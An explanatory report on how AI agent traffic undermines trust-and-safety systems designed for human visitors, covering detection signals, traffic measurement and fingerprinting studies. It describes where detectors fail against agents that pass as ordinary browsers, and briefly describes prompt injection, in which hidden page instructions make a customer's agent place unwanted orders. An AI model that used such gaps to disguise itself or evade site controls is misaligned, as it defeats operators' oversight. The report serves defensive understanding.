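# How AI agent traffic weakens trust and safety systems built for human users

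## What trust and safety systems do, and what they assume about human users

Trust and safety is the work of keeping an online service free of fraud, abuse, spam and harmful content, and the term also covers the systems that do this work. Much of the work is telling people from bots, which are programs that send requests to a website without a person performing each step. Bots make roughly 57 percent of web requests, according to a count by the security company Cloudflare reported in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Most sites welcome some bots, such as the crawlers that build search indexes.

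An AI agent is a newer kind of bot in which a language model chooses and carries out steps on websites to reach a goal set in plain language. An agent that acts for a particular user with that user's permission, often inside the user's own account, is a delegated agent. Delegated agents are hard for a website's defences to handle because they are both automated and legitimate, and most of those defences treat automation as a strong sign that traffic is illegitimate.

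### One visit to an online shop

A shop that sells kitchen equipment might run a forum where customers review what they bought. The shop has several chances to check someone who buys a kettle and returns a week later to review it.

When a visitor arrives, the shop has little information about them. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists three kinds of signal a server can see: those that come with every connection, such as a network (IP) address; those the visitor's software sends optionally, such as the "user agent" text naming the browser; and those the server records itself, such as the time. The shop compares the address with lists of addresses that have caused trouble before, and the browser's technical traits, its fingerprint, with those of known bots. A rate limit caps how many requests one address may send in a given time. The shop may also publish a robots.txt file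 listing pages that crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it.

If doubt remains, the shop issues a challenge. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Some versions show no puzzle and instead score cursor movements, cookies and browsing history in the background (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*). A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation before the page opens, which takes little computing power for one visit but a lot for a million.

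At sign-up, the shop confirms that an email address or phone number works and looks for clusters of new accounts that share a device or payment card. At login, it checks the password and watches for credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries large numbers of username and password pairs stolen from another site. At purchase, fraud screening scores the order on whether the card fits the account's history, whether the delivery address is new, and whether one buyer is buying up all the stock. When the customer posts a review, moderation filters check the text for spam or abuse and the account for signs of coordination with others. Finally, the shop enforces its rules by deleting the review, canceling the order or suspending the account, and hopes that the offender cannot easily come back.

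### Four premises about people

These checks all assume that a legitimate visitor acts at the speed, cost and volume of one person. This human-pace assumption combines four premises, and each defence relies on some of them more than others.

Rate limits, caps on login attempts, and fraud rules that flag a checkout completed in seconds all assume that people act slowly. In an example from Cloudflare, a server allows each visitor 10 requests a second but raises the cap to 100 for a busy address that appears to belong to a VPN (a service that many people share). The higher cap assumes that many people are using the address, each clicking at a human pace. A single AI agent does not obviously break this assumption. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum on a test site. The agents typically finished a task within three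 minutes, though the slowest took up to ten on the flight booking. Developers are shortening those times. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a tool that lets its model, Claude, take several actions per turn instead of one. But volume probably strains the assumption more than speed does, since one user can start ten agents at once and leave them running unattended.

CAPTCHAs limit abuse by requiring human attention, which is scarce. A ten-second puzzle is a small nuisance to one customer, but a spammer who needs 100,000 passes must find about 280 hours of human labour. Spammers could already buy this labour cheaply before agents arrived, through what Fayolle and colleagues describe as CAPTCHA farms, where underpaid workers solve the tests on behalf of bots. Review moderation relies on the same scarcity, though less visibly. A specific, well-written paragraph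 about a kettle used to take someone several minutes, so the effort was weak evidence of sincerity, but a language model can now produce one with almost no human effort.

Trust and safety systems assume that each person holds few accounts. Sign-up checks try to keep this true, and purchase limits of two per customer, forum vote counts and suspensions all depend on it. Cloudflare points out that on the open web a blocked visitor can start a new account with no damage to its reputation, so the force of a ban depends on how hard it is to get a new one. Account farming, the creation and upkeep of many accounts for sale or coordinated use, exploited this long before AI agents could fill in forms. Delegated agents create the opposite problem, because an agent can work inside its user's account. One account then carries the actions of a person and perhaps several programs, and a suspension for the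 agent's mistake penalizes the customer.

Trust and safety systems assume that automation is a sign of bad intent. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes the old rule of thumb in web security as "bots bad, humans good". Fingerprinting at arrival and background challenges rely on this rule. They estimate whether a visitor is automated, and the site treats that estimate as a proxy for whether the visitor is harmful. The rule always had exceptions, which site operators handled with a short list of approved crawlers. Cloudflare now writes about "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans".

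Delegated agents directly contradict this last premise, that automation reveals intent. When speed, cost or the number of accounts changes, an operator can at least try a tighter limit or a more expensive challenge. Better detection doesn't restore the link between automation and intent, because knowing whether a customer is a program no longer settles whether a shop should sell to it.

### Scrapers, scripted browsers and agents

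Fayolle and colleagues sort bots by how they are built. Simple scrapers, such as the command-line tool cURL, download a page's raw code. They are very cheap to operate in bulk, but without a browser they cannot run the JavaScript that most modern pages contain. Scripted browsers use a framework such as Selenium, Puppeteer or Playwright to drive a real browser through steps that a programmer wrote in advance. They load pages as a customer's browser would, but often get stuck when something unscripted appears, such as a CAPTCHA.

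AI agents mostly add a language model to a scripted browser. The security vendor HUMAN Security examined a broad range of agents, and its *AI Agent Detection* (2026) reports that every one ran on at least one of those three frameworks. Agents therefore click using existing methods, but a model now chooses each click after seeing the page, so an unexpected pop-up or a redesigned menu need not stop them. A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it works this way. Fayolle and colleagues class two OpenAI products with the simple scrapers: GPTBot, which gathers training data, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer a chatbot user's question.

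An agent's traffic also looks different depending on where its browser runs. A cloud agent uses a browser on its provider's servers, so its requests come from data-centre addresses that the provider can publish. A local agent uses a browser on the user's device, through an extension such as Claude for Chrome or a purpose-built browser such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Its traffic leaves through the household's internet connection, usually under the name of an ordinary Chrome-type browser, and Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the address nor the name distinguishes it from a person's traffic. Even when the browser is local, the model may still run in a data centre and send instructions to the device.

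### How an agent works through a page

An agent runs in a loop that developers' documentation describes in much the same way from company to company. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* both set it out for programmers. For the kettle it goes roughly like this:

1. The user types a request: buy a steel kettle for under £40.
2. The software around the model captures the current page and sends it to the model. The capture may be a screenshot, the page's underlying structure, or both.
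3. The model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, some text to type or a scroll. Newer versions can return a short batch.
4. The software performs the actions in the browser, in order.
5. It captures the page again and returns to step 3, until the model asks for no further action or the loop reaches a limit on its length.

Agents use real browsers because plenty of useful work is done through web pages with no public API (a separate channel through which programs can place orders or fetch records), as OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) notes. The agent therefore uses the checkout that the shop built for people. As a side effect, the shop receives traffic from a real browser that runs its scripts and renders its pages, which is much of what the arrival checks test for.

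The user may also return partway through a session. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it solves a CAPTCHA, posts something or confirms a payment, while permission given at the start can cover logging in. A shop cannot rely on developers following this advice, but one session can pass from person to program and back. Lee and Elmore report seeing such handovers across Cloudflare's network and argue that a single check at the start of a session misses them.

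### Four cases

Agents and their imitators reach the shop in four forms, which call for different responses.

A declared delegated agent, such as the cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, acts for a customer and identifies the company that operates it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser signs each request using Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for cryptographic signatures that prove who operates an automated client, and the shop can check the signature against keys that OpenAI publishes. This declaration is easy to overlook. When the programmer Simon Willison inspected a request from the earlier ChatGPT agent in August 2025, the user agent text named ordinary Chrome, and only the signature headers pointed to OpenAI. Google identifies Google-Agent more plainly, by name in the user agent text and by a published set of addresses, though this applies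 only to agents hosted on Google's own infrastructure. Both methods tell the shop who operates the agent, but not which customer it is acting for. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists ChatGPT agent's access as "intermediary", Cloudflare's term for bots that end users can control.

The undeclared delegated agent also acts for a customer, but looks like any other browser. The leading example is Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant made by the AI company Perplexity. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, while the user's own browser handles all communication with the shop. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to adopt a user agent text that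 would have let Amazon identify the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the injunction, reasoning that the user and not Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers under the anti-hacking statute. The court tied its ruling to Comet's design, in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). It also left Amazon free to enforce its own terms of service. In September the court let the decision stand (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

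The attacker's agent uses the same software for abuse. Fayolle and colleagues list credential stuffing and ticket scalping among the jobs that agents can automate. An attacker can also hijack someone else's agent, so attackers' agents and customers' agents are not always distinct. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes prompt injection, in which web pages carry hidden instructions for visiting agents, and warns that these agents often hold their users' credentials and can make purchases. The shop would then receive an order that the customer never wanted, placed by the customer's own agent through the customer's real account.

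An impostor bot is an ordinary scraper or scripted browser that claims to be a well-known agent. Any bot can copy an agent's user agent text, and it gains more by doing so as more shops admit agents by name. Panero made OpenAI's argument for signatures in *OpenAI Use Case*, a presentation to the body that sets internet standards, calling non-standard headers "spoofable" and lists of addresses "brittle".

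### Abuse let through, customers shut out

A defence can fail by admitting an abusive visitor (a false negative) or by treating a legitimate visitor as abusive or automated (a false positive). False positives were a problem before AI agents existed. Cloudflare mentions people who use screen readers and employees whose company routes all their traffic through a shared proxy, and both can look unusual to a system tuned to a typical browser.

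Suppose the shop gets 10,000 visits a day, 200 of them abusive, and its detector blocks 95 percent of the abusive visits and 1 percent of the legitimate ones. It misses 10 attacks and blocks 98 legitimate visits. Now suppose 5 percent of legitimate visits come through delegated agents, and the detector blocks 90 percent of those because it looks for automation. It now blocks about 534 legitimate visits, even though the detector hasn't changed. The shop could exempt any visit that looks like it comes from an agent, which would reduce the number of blocked legitimate visits to about 93. But if half of the abusive visits also come from agents, the exemption would raise the number of missed attacks from 10 to 105.

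Published detection rates need careful reading because a detector that misses automation has not always missed abuse. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent*, found that three detectors trained only to separate people from bots labelled between 30 and 39 percent of agent sessions as human. Whether any of those errors let abuse through depends on who sent the agent. For example, a shop that mistakes a customer's agent for the customer may have lost nothing.

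The two sides of a sale also don't always agree on what counts as a mistake. If Amazon blocks Comet under a rule it announced in advance, Amazon considers the block correct, but a customer who asked Comet to buy a kettle may consider it a mistake because the kettle was never ordered.

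## Measuring how much traffic comes from AI agents

The calculation for the kitchen shop assumed that 5 percent of legitimate visits came through delegated agents. A real operator needs to measure this share, because it determines how many customers a detector shuts out. In the few counts that cover all visits, agents account for far less than 1 percent in 2026, though their traffic is growing quickly and every count misses some of it.

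Almost all of these counts come from companies that sell bot detection or agent management, which benefit when customers believe that agents are numerous and hard to identify. Outsiders cannot check the figures because they are based on private traffic data. The figures are often less dramatic once it is clear what each one is a share of.

### Names, addresses and behaviour

A security company sorts the visits to its customers' sites using three kinds of evidence. The simplest is the name a program gives in its user agent text, but impostors inflate counts based on these names. The bot-detection company DataDome found 16.4 million requests in early 2026 that falsely carried the name of Meta's training crawler. At one marketplace in October, a credential stuffing operation using a popular agent's name made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence, another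 security company, counted across five industries that week (Pogorelec, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, 2026). Counting by name also misses agents that give no name. In an example from PPC Land, a price-comparison agent views a product 40 times in an hour, and standard analytics show 40 separate human visits.

Network addresses can reveal some agents that don't identify themselves by name. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. But it runs on a cloud machine, and 99.3 percent of the requests in a DataDome sample came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, as Pogorelec reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Checking for these addresses doesn't help detect agents that run on a user's own device.

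Undeclared agents then have to be identified by their behaviour. Kevin Gosschalk, who runs the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs, told Hinton for *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (2026) that Arkose looks at the browser an agent drives and the timing of its reasoning loop. Cequence caught one undeclared agent through a browser update. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills, all while identifying themselves as a desktop browser. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt a new version of that browser, but about 98 percent of this traffic was using it within 48 hours, which suggested that one operator was updating a fleet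 of cloud browsers.

HUMAN Security's monthly *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) counts agents using their declared names, their behaviour and, where a site has them, direct integrations. A company can't learn from any combination of these methods how many agents it has missed, because it records each missed agent as a person. If a commercial tool missed agents as often as the detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested, the true number would be roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the published one. Commercial tools may well do better on familiar agents and worse on new ones.

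Measured agent traffic can also rise because detection has improved. DataDome detected Muse only in the last nine days of September, so its figures for that month leave out the agent's first two weeks.

### Large growth from a small base

Traffic from AI agents grew 7,851 percent in 2025, or roughly eighty-fold, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). Fortune (2026) cited the figure as part of a surge that is "massive everywhere you look". HUMAN Security cautions that the 2024 volumes were very low. In December 2025, agents still made up only 1.7 percent of traffic from all AI systems, while crawlers collecting training data made up 74 percent and scrapers fetching current information for AI products made up 24 percent. Subtracting the crawlers' and scrapers' shares for the whole year leaves only about 0.6 percent for agents. Their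 share of all the traffic a site receives was smaller still, because AI systems generate only part of it.

Growth has also been uneven. Akamai (2026), which delivers web pages for many large sites, saw agent traffic fall in nearly every industry after the sales week at the end of November 2025. HUMAN Security's count fell 3.8 percent in July 2026 and rose 27 percent in August. Rijo reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026) that, after Muse arrived, October's total was 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's, and that Muse sent 59 percent of October's traffic. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse.

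The companies agree that Muse grew fast but disagree about what happened to other agents in September. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose saw the other agents' sessions stay roughly flat. DataDome's count of requests from agentic browsers, its category for agents that drive a browser, more than tripled even excluding Muse. HUMAN Security's figures imply that traffic from the other agents nearly doubled. Each company protects different customers and watches different pages, so all three may be right about what they saw. A shop could not safely apply any of their growth rates to its own traffic.

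Shares within agent traffic can also be misleading when total agent traffic changes. Comet's share at HUMAN Security fell from 40.7 percent in August to 3.6 percent in October, but its requests fell by only about 30 percent because the total grew about eightfold.

### What agents do when they arrive

HUMAN Security found that 77 percent of agent activity in 2025 was on product and search pages. Account pages received 8.8 percent, login pages 5 percent and checkout pages 2.3 percent. By October 2026, the share on product and search pages had risen to 85 percent and the share on checkout pages had fallen to 1.9 percent, although the number of checkout requests roughly doubled that month.

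Agents may shop often even though checkout pages make up a small share of their requests. Suppose an agent opens 20 product pages on every shopping trip, then one checkout page if it decides to buy. Checkout pages would account for less than 5 percent of requests even if every trip reached the checkout, and a 2.3 percent share would mean that nearly half the trips did. The share can also overstate how often agents buy. HUMAN Security describes agents at checkout as making transactions "without direct human involvement", but a request for a checkout page doesn't show whether a purchase followed or whether the user took over to confirm it. Blocking also affects the share. HUMAN Security's customers blocked 21.9 percent of agent traffic in August 2026, and an agent blocked on a product page never reaches the checkout.

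Cequence counted whole visits rather than individual requests in a sample from mid-October, which is closer to what fraud teams want to know. Of 281,627 agent visits across five industries, 85 percent involved reading pages or comparing products. HUMAN Security's 85 percent is a share of requests, so the match is a coincidence. About one visit in seven, or some 40,000, went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. The sample contains only agents, so it cannot show how common they are.

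### A retailer with fewer than 100 agent requests

Glazier (2026), who directs threat research at Cequence, reports a much smaller number in *2026 Verizon DBIR*. A large beauty retailer handles more than 150 million API requests a day, and fewer than 100 of them come from AI agents using agentic commerce protocols. These protocols are agreed formats that let an agent look up products and place orders through a shop's API without opening its web pages.

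Glazier argues more broadly that the alarming numbers come from content delivery networks, which store copies of pages and serve them to visitors. Crawlers mostly request those copies, so crawler traffic looks very large in the networks' data. Far fewer crawlers reach the APIs behind the pages, where customers log in and pay. This is a fair correction to headlines about bots taking over the web, and it runs against the commercial interest of a company that sells protection against bots.

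But the count of fewer than 100 shows only that hardly any agents used the retailer's special channel. It leaves out agents that use the shop's ordinary pages, which are most of the agents that matter for this question. The agent that bought the kettle used those pages in a real browser. Scripts on the pages send the same API requests for an agent as for any other customer, so the purchase would be somewhere among the other 150 million requests, and the protocol count would miss it. This kind of traffic can be heavy. At the telecom carrier, one undeclared agent made at least 19,000 requests a day through pages built for people. Glazier also wrote in June, three months before Muse launched.

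### Arkose's count at logins and checkouts

Arkose measures only the steps where abuse is most costly: logins, registrations, checkouts, password resets and one-time passcodes. Its report for July to September 2026 has the most detailed published figures on agents at those steps, and each figure has a different denominator.

By 30 September, 65.2 percent of Arkose's customers had seen AI agents on protected steps. That is a share of companies, so a bank with a handful of agent logins presumably counts as much as a travel site with thousands. Agents made up about one in 5,200 sessions, or 0.02 percent, so a reader who sees only the first figure will probably greatly overestimate the traffic. Arkose published shares and multiples without totals, so the number of sessions behind any of them is unknown.

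Arkose classified 77.4 percent of agent sessions as legitimate, against 7.9 percent of sessions from known bots. It counts only named products as AI agents and all other automation as bots, including attack agents that people build themselves. Gosschalk acknowledged that this explains "a meaningful part" of the gap. For example, if 774 of 1,000 agent sessions were legitimate, also counting 500 sessions by homemade attack agents would lower the legitimate share to 52 percent. The 77.4 percent figure therefore describes mainstream products, and a shop can't use it to estimate how likely an unknown agent is to be legitimate.

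Arkose also reported that it could link no Muse session to an attack, but Meta, which owns Muse, is an Arkose customer. Muse had been available for only three weeks when the quarter ended, and a dispute over a fraudulent purchase can take longer than that to reach a shop. The more than 30-fold rise in Muse sessions during September is measured from the days around its launch, when almost nobody had it.

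Of the legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's data, 97.7 percent had no verified identity, meaning no valid Web Bot Auth signature. An agent without a signature may still give its name, so this figure doesn't measure how many agents hid their identity. ChatGPT agent signed 78.4 percent of its sessions, but signed sessions from all agents made up only 2.3 percent of the legitimate total. ChatGPT agent therefore accounted for at most about 3 percent of legitimate agent sessions. HUMAN Security put the same product at 19.8 percent of agent traffic in August, so the two companies were evidently measuring quite different populations.

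In the report, Arkose also judged 70.5 percent of registration sessions to be fake-account attempts. That figure covers all traffic at registration pages, but readers could mistake it for a measure of agent traffic because news coverage put it right beside the figures about agents. Gosschalk told Hinton that it shows the risk on steps agents now use, "not fraud agents caused".

### Why the bot totals disagree

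Estimates of total bot traffic vary even more widely. eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* covers an estimate from the annual report of Thales, a security company. The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026) covers another from Fastly, a content delivery network. IBM's *The web's top user?* discusses Cloudflare's running count, and Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* gives a figure covering more than 5,000 websites.

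| Company | Period | Bots' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | 2025 | 53% | Observed web traffic |
| Fastly | July–September 2025 | 29% | Web traffic on its network |
| Cloudflare | Mid-2026 | 57.6% | HTTP requests |
| Known Agents | Latest 90 days | 35% | Visits |

Estimates differ partly because some count requests and others count visitors. A crawler that fetches 500 pages makes 500 requests, and Sandi Besen of IBM Research says one question to a research agent can set off around 20 searches. Counting requests therefore gives bots a larger share than counting visitors would. Rynne Whitnah, also of IBM, says human requests are probably undercounted because Google serves some readers stored copies of pages. Whitnah called Cloudflare's result "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one", because search crawlers and scrapers have been numerous for years.

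The mix of customers may matter more. HUMAN Security found that attempted scraping made up 18 percent of traffic at its median customer in 2025 and 62 percent at a customer in the 90th percentile. A company with more airlines and ticket sellers as customers could therefore report a far higher bot share than one with more local newspapers, even if both counted perfectly. Companies also use different labels. Thales put "bad bots" at 40 percent of traffic, while Fastly put "unwanted" bots at 25 percent. A shop may not want a price scraper on its site even if the scraper breaks no law.

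Figures from Akamai and DataDome don't belong in the table because they cover only AI bots. Akamai reported that AI bot traffic had grown more than 300 percent since the company began tracking it, but didn't give its share of all traffic. Akamai sorts these bots into training crawlers, search crawlers and fetchers, and tracks agents separately. DataDome calls nearly all of them "AI agents". *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026), for example, lists Meta's crawlers as the leading agents. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests from July to September 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers sent 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7 percent of an average month's total. Using DataDome's total to measure requests from AI agents in the narrower sense would overstate their number by a factor of more than 100.

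### Looking for an independent count

An independent measurement would have to come from an organization that can see traffic on many sites and has no product to sell, and few organizations meet both conditions. In academic studies such as the one by Wang and colleagues, researchers run agents on test sites, which shows how agents behave but not how common they are. Even Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which many security teams treat as neutral, uses data from vendors. Cequence has supplied some of the data for four consecutive years.

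Known Agents provides the closest thing to an independent check. It sells analytics for agent traffic, so it also has an interest, though a different one from the fraud-prevention companies. It classes 28 percent of bot traffic as AI-related, mostly search crawlers and scrapers. Agents that use a browser on a person's behalf aren't among the leading types it lists, the smallest of which accounts for 0.2 percent of bot traffic. Since bots make up 35 percent of visits, such agents would account for less than 0.1 percent of all visits. This is consistent with Arkose's figure of one session in 5,200, but both counts would miss an agent that passes for a person.

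A shop can get a better estimate from its own records. The number of sessions with a valid signature is a minimum, and adding those its detector flags as probable agents gives a rough, higher estimate. When a browser is updated, the shop can also check how many cloud agents the detector has missed. To track fraud risk, it should count agents separately at login, sign-up and checkout, because ten agents trying to get into customers' accounts are a much bigger problem than a thousand comparing products.

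## Telling agents from people by browser and behaviour

Few agents sign their requests, so a shop usually has to infer which visitors are agents from technical and behavioural clues. The server sees a visitor's network address and how the visitor's software opens a connection before sending a page. When the page loads, a script can read the browser's traits, then record typing, scrolling and mouse movement. The earlier clues are easy to collect and work well against older bots, but they reveal much less about an agent that uses the same browser as a person, sometimes on the same computer. Behaviour separates current agents from people far better, though the best results come from tests on agents the detector was trained on.

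### Addresses and connections

Address checks rely on people connecting from homes and phones, and programs connecting from data centres. When the developer of a UK website about bin collections sent Meta's agent Muse through the site in early October, the visits seemed to come from ordinary households, even though Muse runs in the cloud. Loosemore (2026), in *How Agents Show Up*, traced five browser sessions to four networks in Southern California, including a cable company and a mobile carrier. Lagonsin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic*, reports a similar finding from Cequence, which saw Muse route its traffic through a consumer VPN.

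DataDome, however, had traced nearly all the Muse requests in its September sample to cloud and content-delivery addresses. Meta may have changed the routing, or the companies may have sampled different traffic. A detector that relies on addresses also tends to find sessions with the expected addresses. Loosemore's first rule looked for desktop Chrome on Linux connecting through Cloudflare or Fastly, and missed the first Muse visit.

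The next clue is the connection fingerprint. To open an encrypted connection, a browser sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Different networking software sends different lists, so a server can often recognise the software before it requests a page. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Agent Are You?*, using their own site with six agents, 30 people and three traditional crawlers. The crawlers were easy to recognise because each used networking software quite unlike a browser's.

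All six agents used versions of Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, and sent nearly identical lists of encryption methods. The clearest difference was whether ChaCha20 came first or last, which split the agents into two groups. Chromium sets this order based on whether the computer has hardware support for another method, AES. The order therefore probably reflects the machine an agent runs on, and a person with a similar machine would send the same list. The classifier never correctly identified the Gemini agent from connection data alone.

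Request headers, the lines of descriptive text sent with each request, revealed more. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents in the study named "headless" Chrome, a version that runs without a visible window, and omitted the usual language preference. In 89 percent of cases, Browser Use, an open-source agent, described its requests in ways no real browser would. Skyvern, another open-source agent, made none of these mistakes, but the order of its headers varied more than it would in a person's browser. Loosemore found no clue in Muse's headers either, and they included a British language setting that matched the user's.

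### Traits of the browser

A script on the page can read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone, graphics hardware and many other details. In FP-Agent, the May 2026 study from the University of California, Davis, Wang and colleagues tested how much these details reveal. They recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from seven agents:

- OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT agent
- Anthropic's Claude for Chrome
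- Perplexity's Comet
- Meta's Manus
- the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern

Each agent completed 1,000 trials, split across the study's flight-booking, shopping and forum tasks. On their own computers, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks and produced 546 sessions. Every visitor received a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced each session. They trained a classifier on 80 percent of the sessions and tested it on the rest. The classifier assigned each test session one of eight labels, one for people and one for each agent.

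The study measures success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of sessions given a label that really belong to it, and recall is the share of sessions belonging to a label that the classifier finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier labels 100 sessions as Comet and is right about 90 of them, but there were 150 Comet sessions in total. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.72. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. With several labels, researchers usually average the F1 scores for each label.

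Using browser features alone, the classifier reached an average F1 of about 0.82. It mostly confused agents with one another. Atlas, Claude and Browser Use produced the same fingerprint on the researchers' MacBook, so the classifier labelled them all Atlas. No student's computer shared a fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because the agents ran on different computers from the students'. When a customer runs Claude for Chrome on her own laptop, the shop may see the same browser fingerprint whether she or Claude is clicking, so 0.82 is probably too high for local agents.

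Cloud agents are easier to spot because they run on unusual computers. ChatGPT agent consistently reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, while Manus reported no fonts. Loosemore found that Muse's browser drew its graphics in software, while the two computers and one phone he had used himself all reported a real graphics card. That is a small comparison, and some legitimate visitors, such as employees on virtual desktops, may also lack a graphics card. These traits come from the provider's machines and can change whenever the provider changes those machines.

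Loosemore also found that an agent may identify itself when asked. When he let Muse choose how to look up a bin collection, it used the site's API instead of a browser. The API's short guide includes a request for agents to give their names, and Muse did. Asking only helps with agents that cooperate, but this suggests that some agents go undeclared because websites have no standard way to ask.

### Typing, scrolling and clicking

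Wang and colleagues got much better results from behaviour. The 50 behavioural features alone gave an F1 of 0.9994, and adding the browser features raised it to 1.

Typing was one of the strongest signals. ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole phrases into text boxes. ChatGPT agent used the Windows paste shortcut even when its browser identified itself as running on a Mac. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a box without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus did press keys, but the gaps between presses averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds, compared with about 120 for a person typing 100 words a minute. The students' timing also varied far more, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last.

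Agents scrolled in jumps. Those that read the page's underlying structure tended to move straight to the item they wanted, while those that work from screenshots moved down in steps and looked at the page again after each one. The students generally scrolled for longer and less evenly, although ChatGPT agent scrolled further than they did. Agents' pointers appeared at the target and clicked, without the continuous path that students' pointers left across the page.

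Agents also pause while the model generates its next action. Akamai often saw gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse actions. Its researchers trained a transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots, to process mouse events in sequence, like words in a sentence. Akamai says such a model can learn from the relationships among a few events, which would help on short visits.

People can produce each of these signals too. Password managers fill in boxes without keystrokes, people paste addresses, and a phone has no mouse pointer. Someone who navigates a computer by keyboard or voice may also leave no mouse path. The students in the FP-Agent study were a narrow sample of internet users, so the study probably understates how often people behave like agents.

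The behavioural results also depended heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues retrained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third:

| Task left out of training | Behaviour only | Behaviour and browser traits |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The tasks call for different actions, so the training data from shopping and forum posts contains little that resembles filling in a long booking form. Adding browser features recovered most of the loss, but this may be misleading. The same students and test computers supplied data for all three tasks, so the classifier could rely partly on matching machines to those in its training data. A shop could not do this with a new customer.

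Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. The behaviour-only classifier improved until about three minutes into a session, by which time most agents had finished the task. The combined classifier levelled off after about one minute. That may be soon enough to protect a checkout at the end of a long shopping session, but it is too late to stop an agent from reading the first few pages.

Wang and colleagues then switched on two of Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents through the site again. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and was probably recognised because it identified itself. They also stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet kept working from the user's computer. FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but it had been trained on all of them, and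 the study did not test Cloudflare's paid products. The comparison therefore shows a gap in the free controls, but does not show that FP-Agent would do better on a real website.

### Unfamiliar agents and imitation

A shop will encounter agents released after it trained its detector, and some operators will try to make their agents behave like people. Two other 2026 studies help show how well fingerprints might work in these cases.

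Kang and colleagues ran each of their six agents 30 times through a series of small tasks, such as finding a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over it. Classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.74 using connection data, 0.79 using headers, 0.85 using request timing and 1 using behaviour. The combined classifier was least reliable early on, with an F1 only a little above 0.6 after three requests.

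All 30 people in this study used the same laptop, supplied by the researchers. The classifier identified people from connection data with an F1 of 0.97, but it may largely have been recognising that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features likely to reveal the source of a visit, the score fell to 0.84. Behavioural data still gave a perfect score, since the participants moved and typed in their own ways, but the sample was only 30 people.

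In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website that already knows a visitor is an agent can tell which language model is choosing the actions. They gave 14 models the same research and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon and recorded their clicks, scrolls and pauses. Scores for individual models on a single set of tasks ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, and the average on complete sessions was 0.75. Random guessing would have scored about 0.07. Identification needed a fair amount of activity, with an average score of 0.27 after 10 events and 0.72 after 100.

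These fingerprints depended on the harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, even though the models were the same. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. This also matters for ordinary detection, because a company can replace the harness without announcing a new agent.

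| Study | What the classifier tells apart | Test on unfamiliar agents | Test of imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents and people | None | None |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents and people, plus crawlers from network data | None | None |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, with no people in the data | Weak results | Random delays and fixed instructions only |

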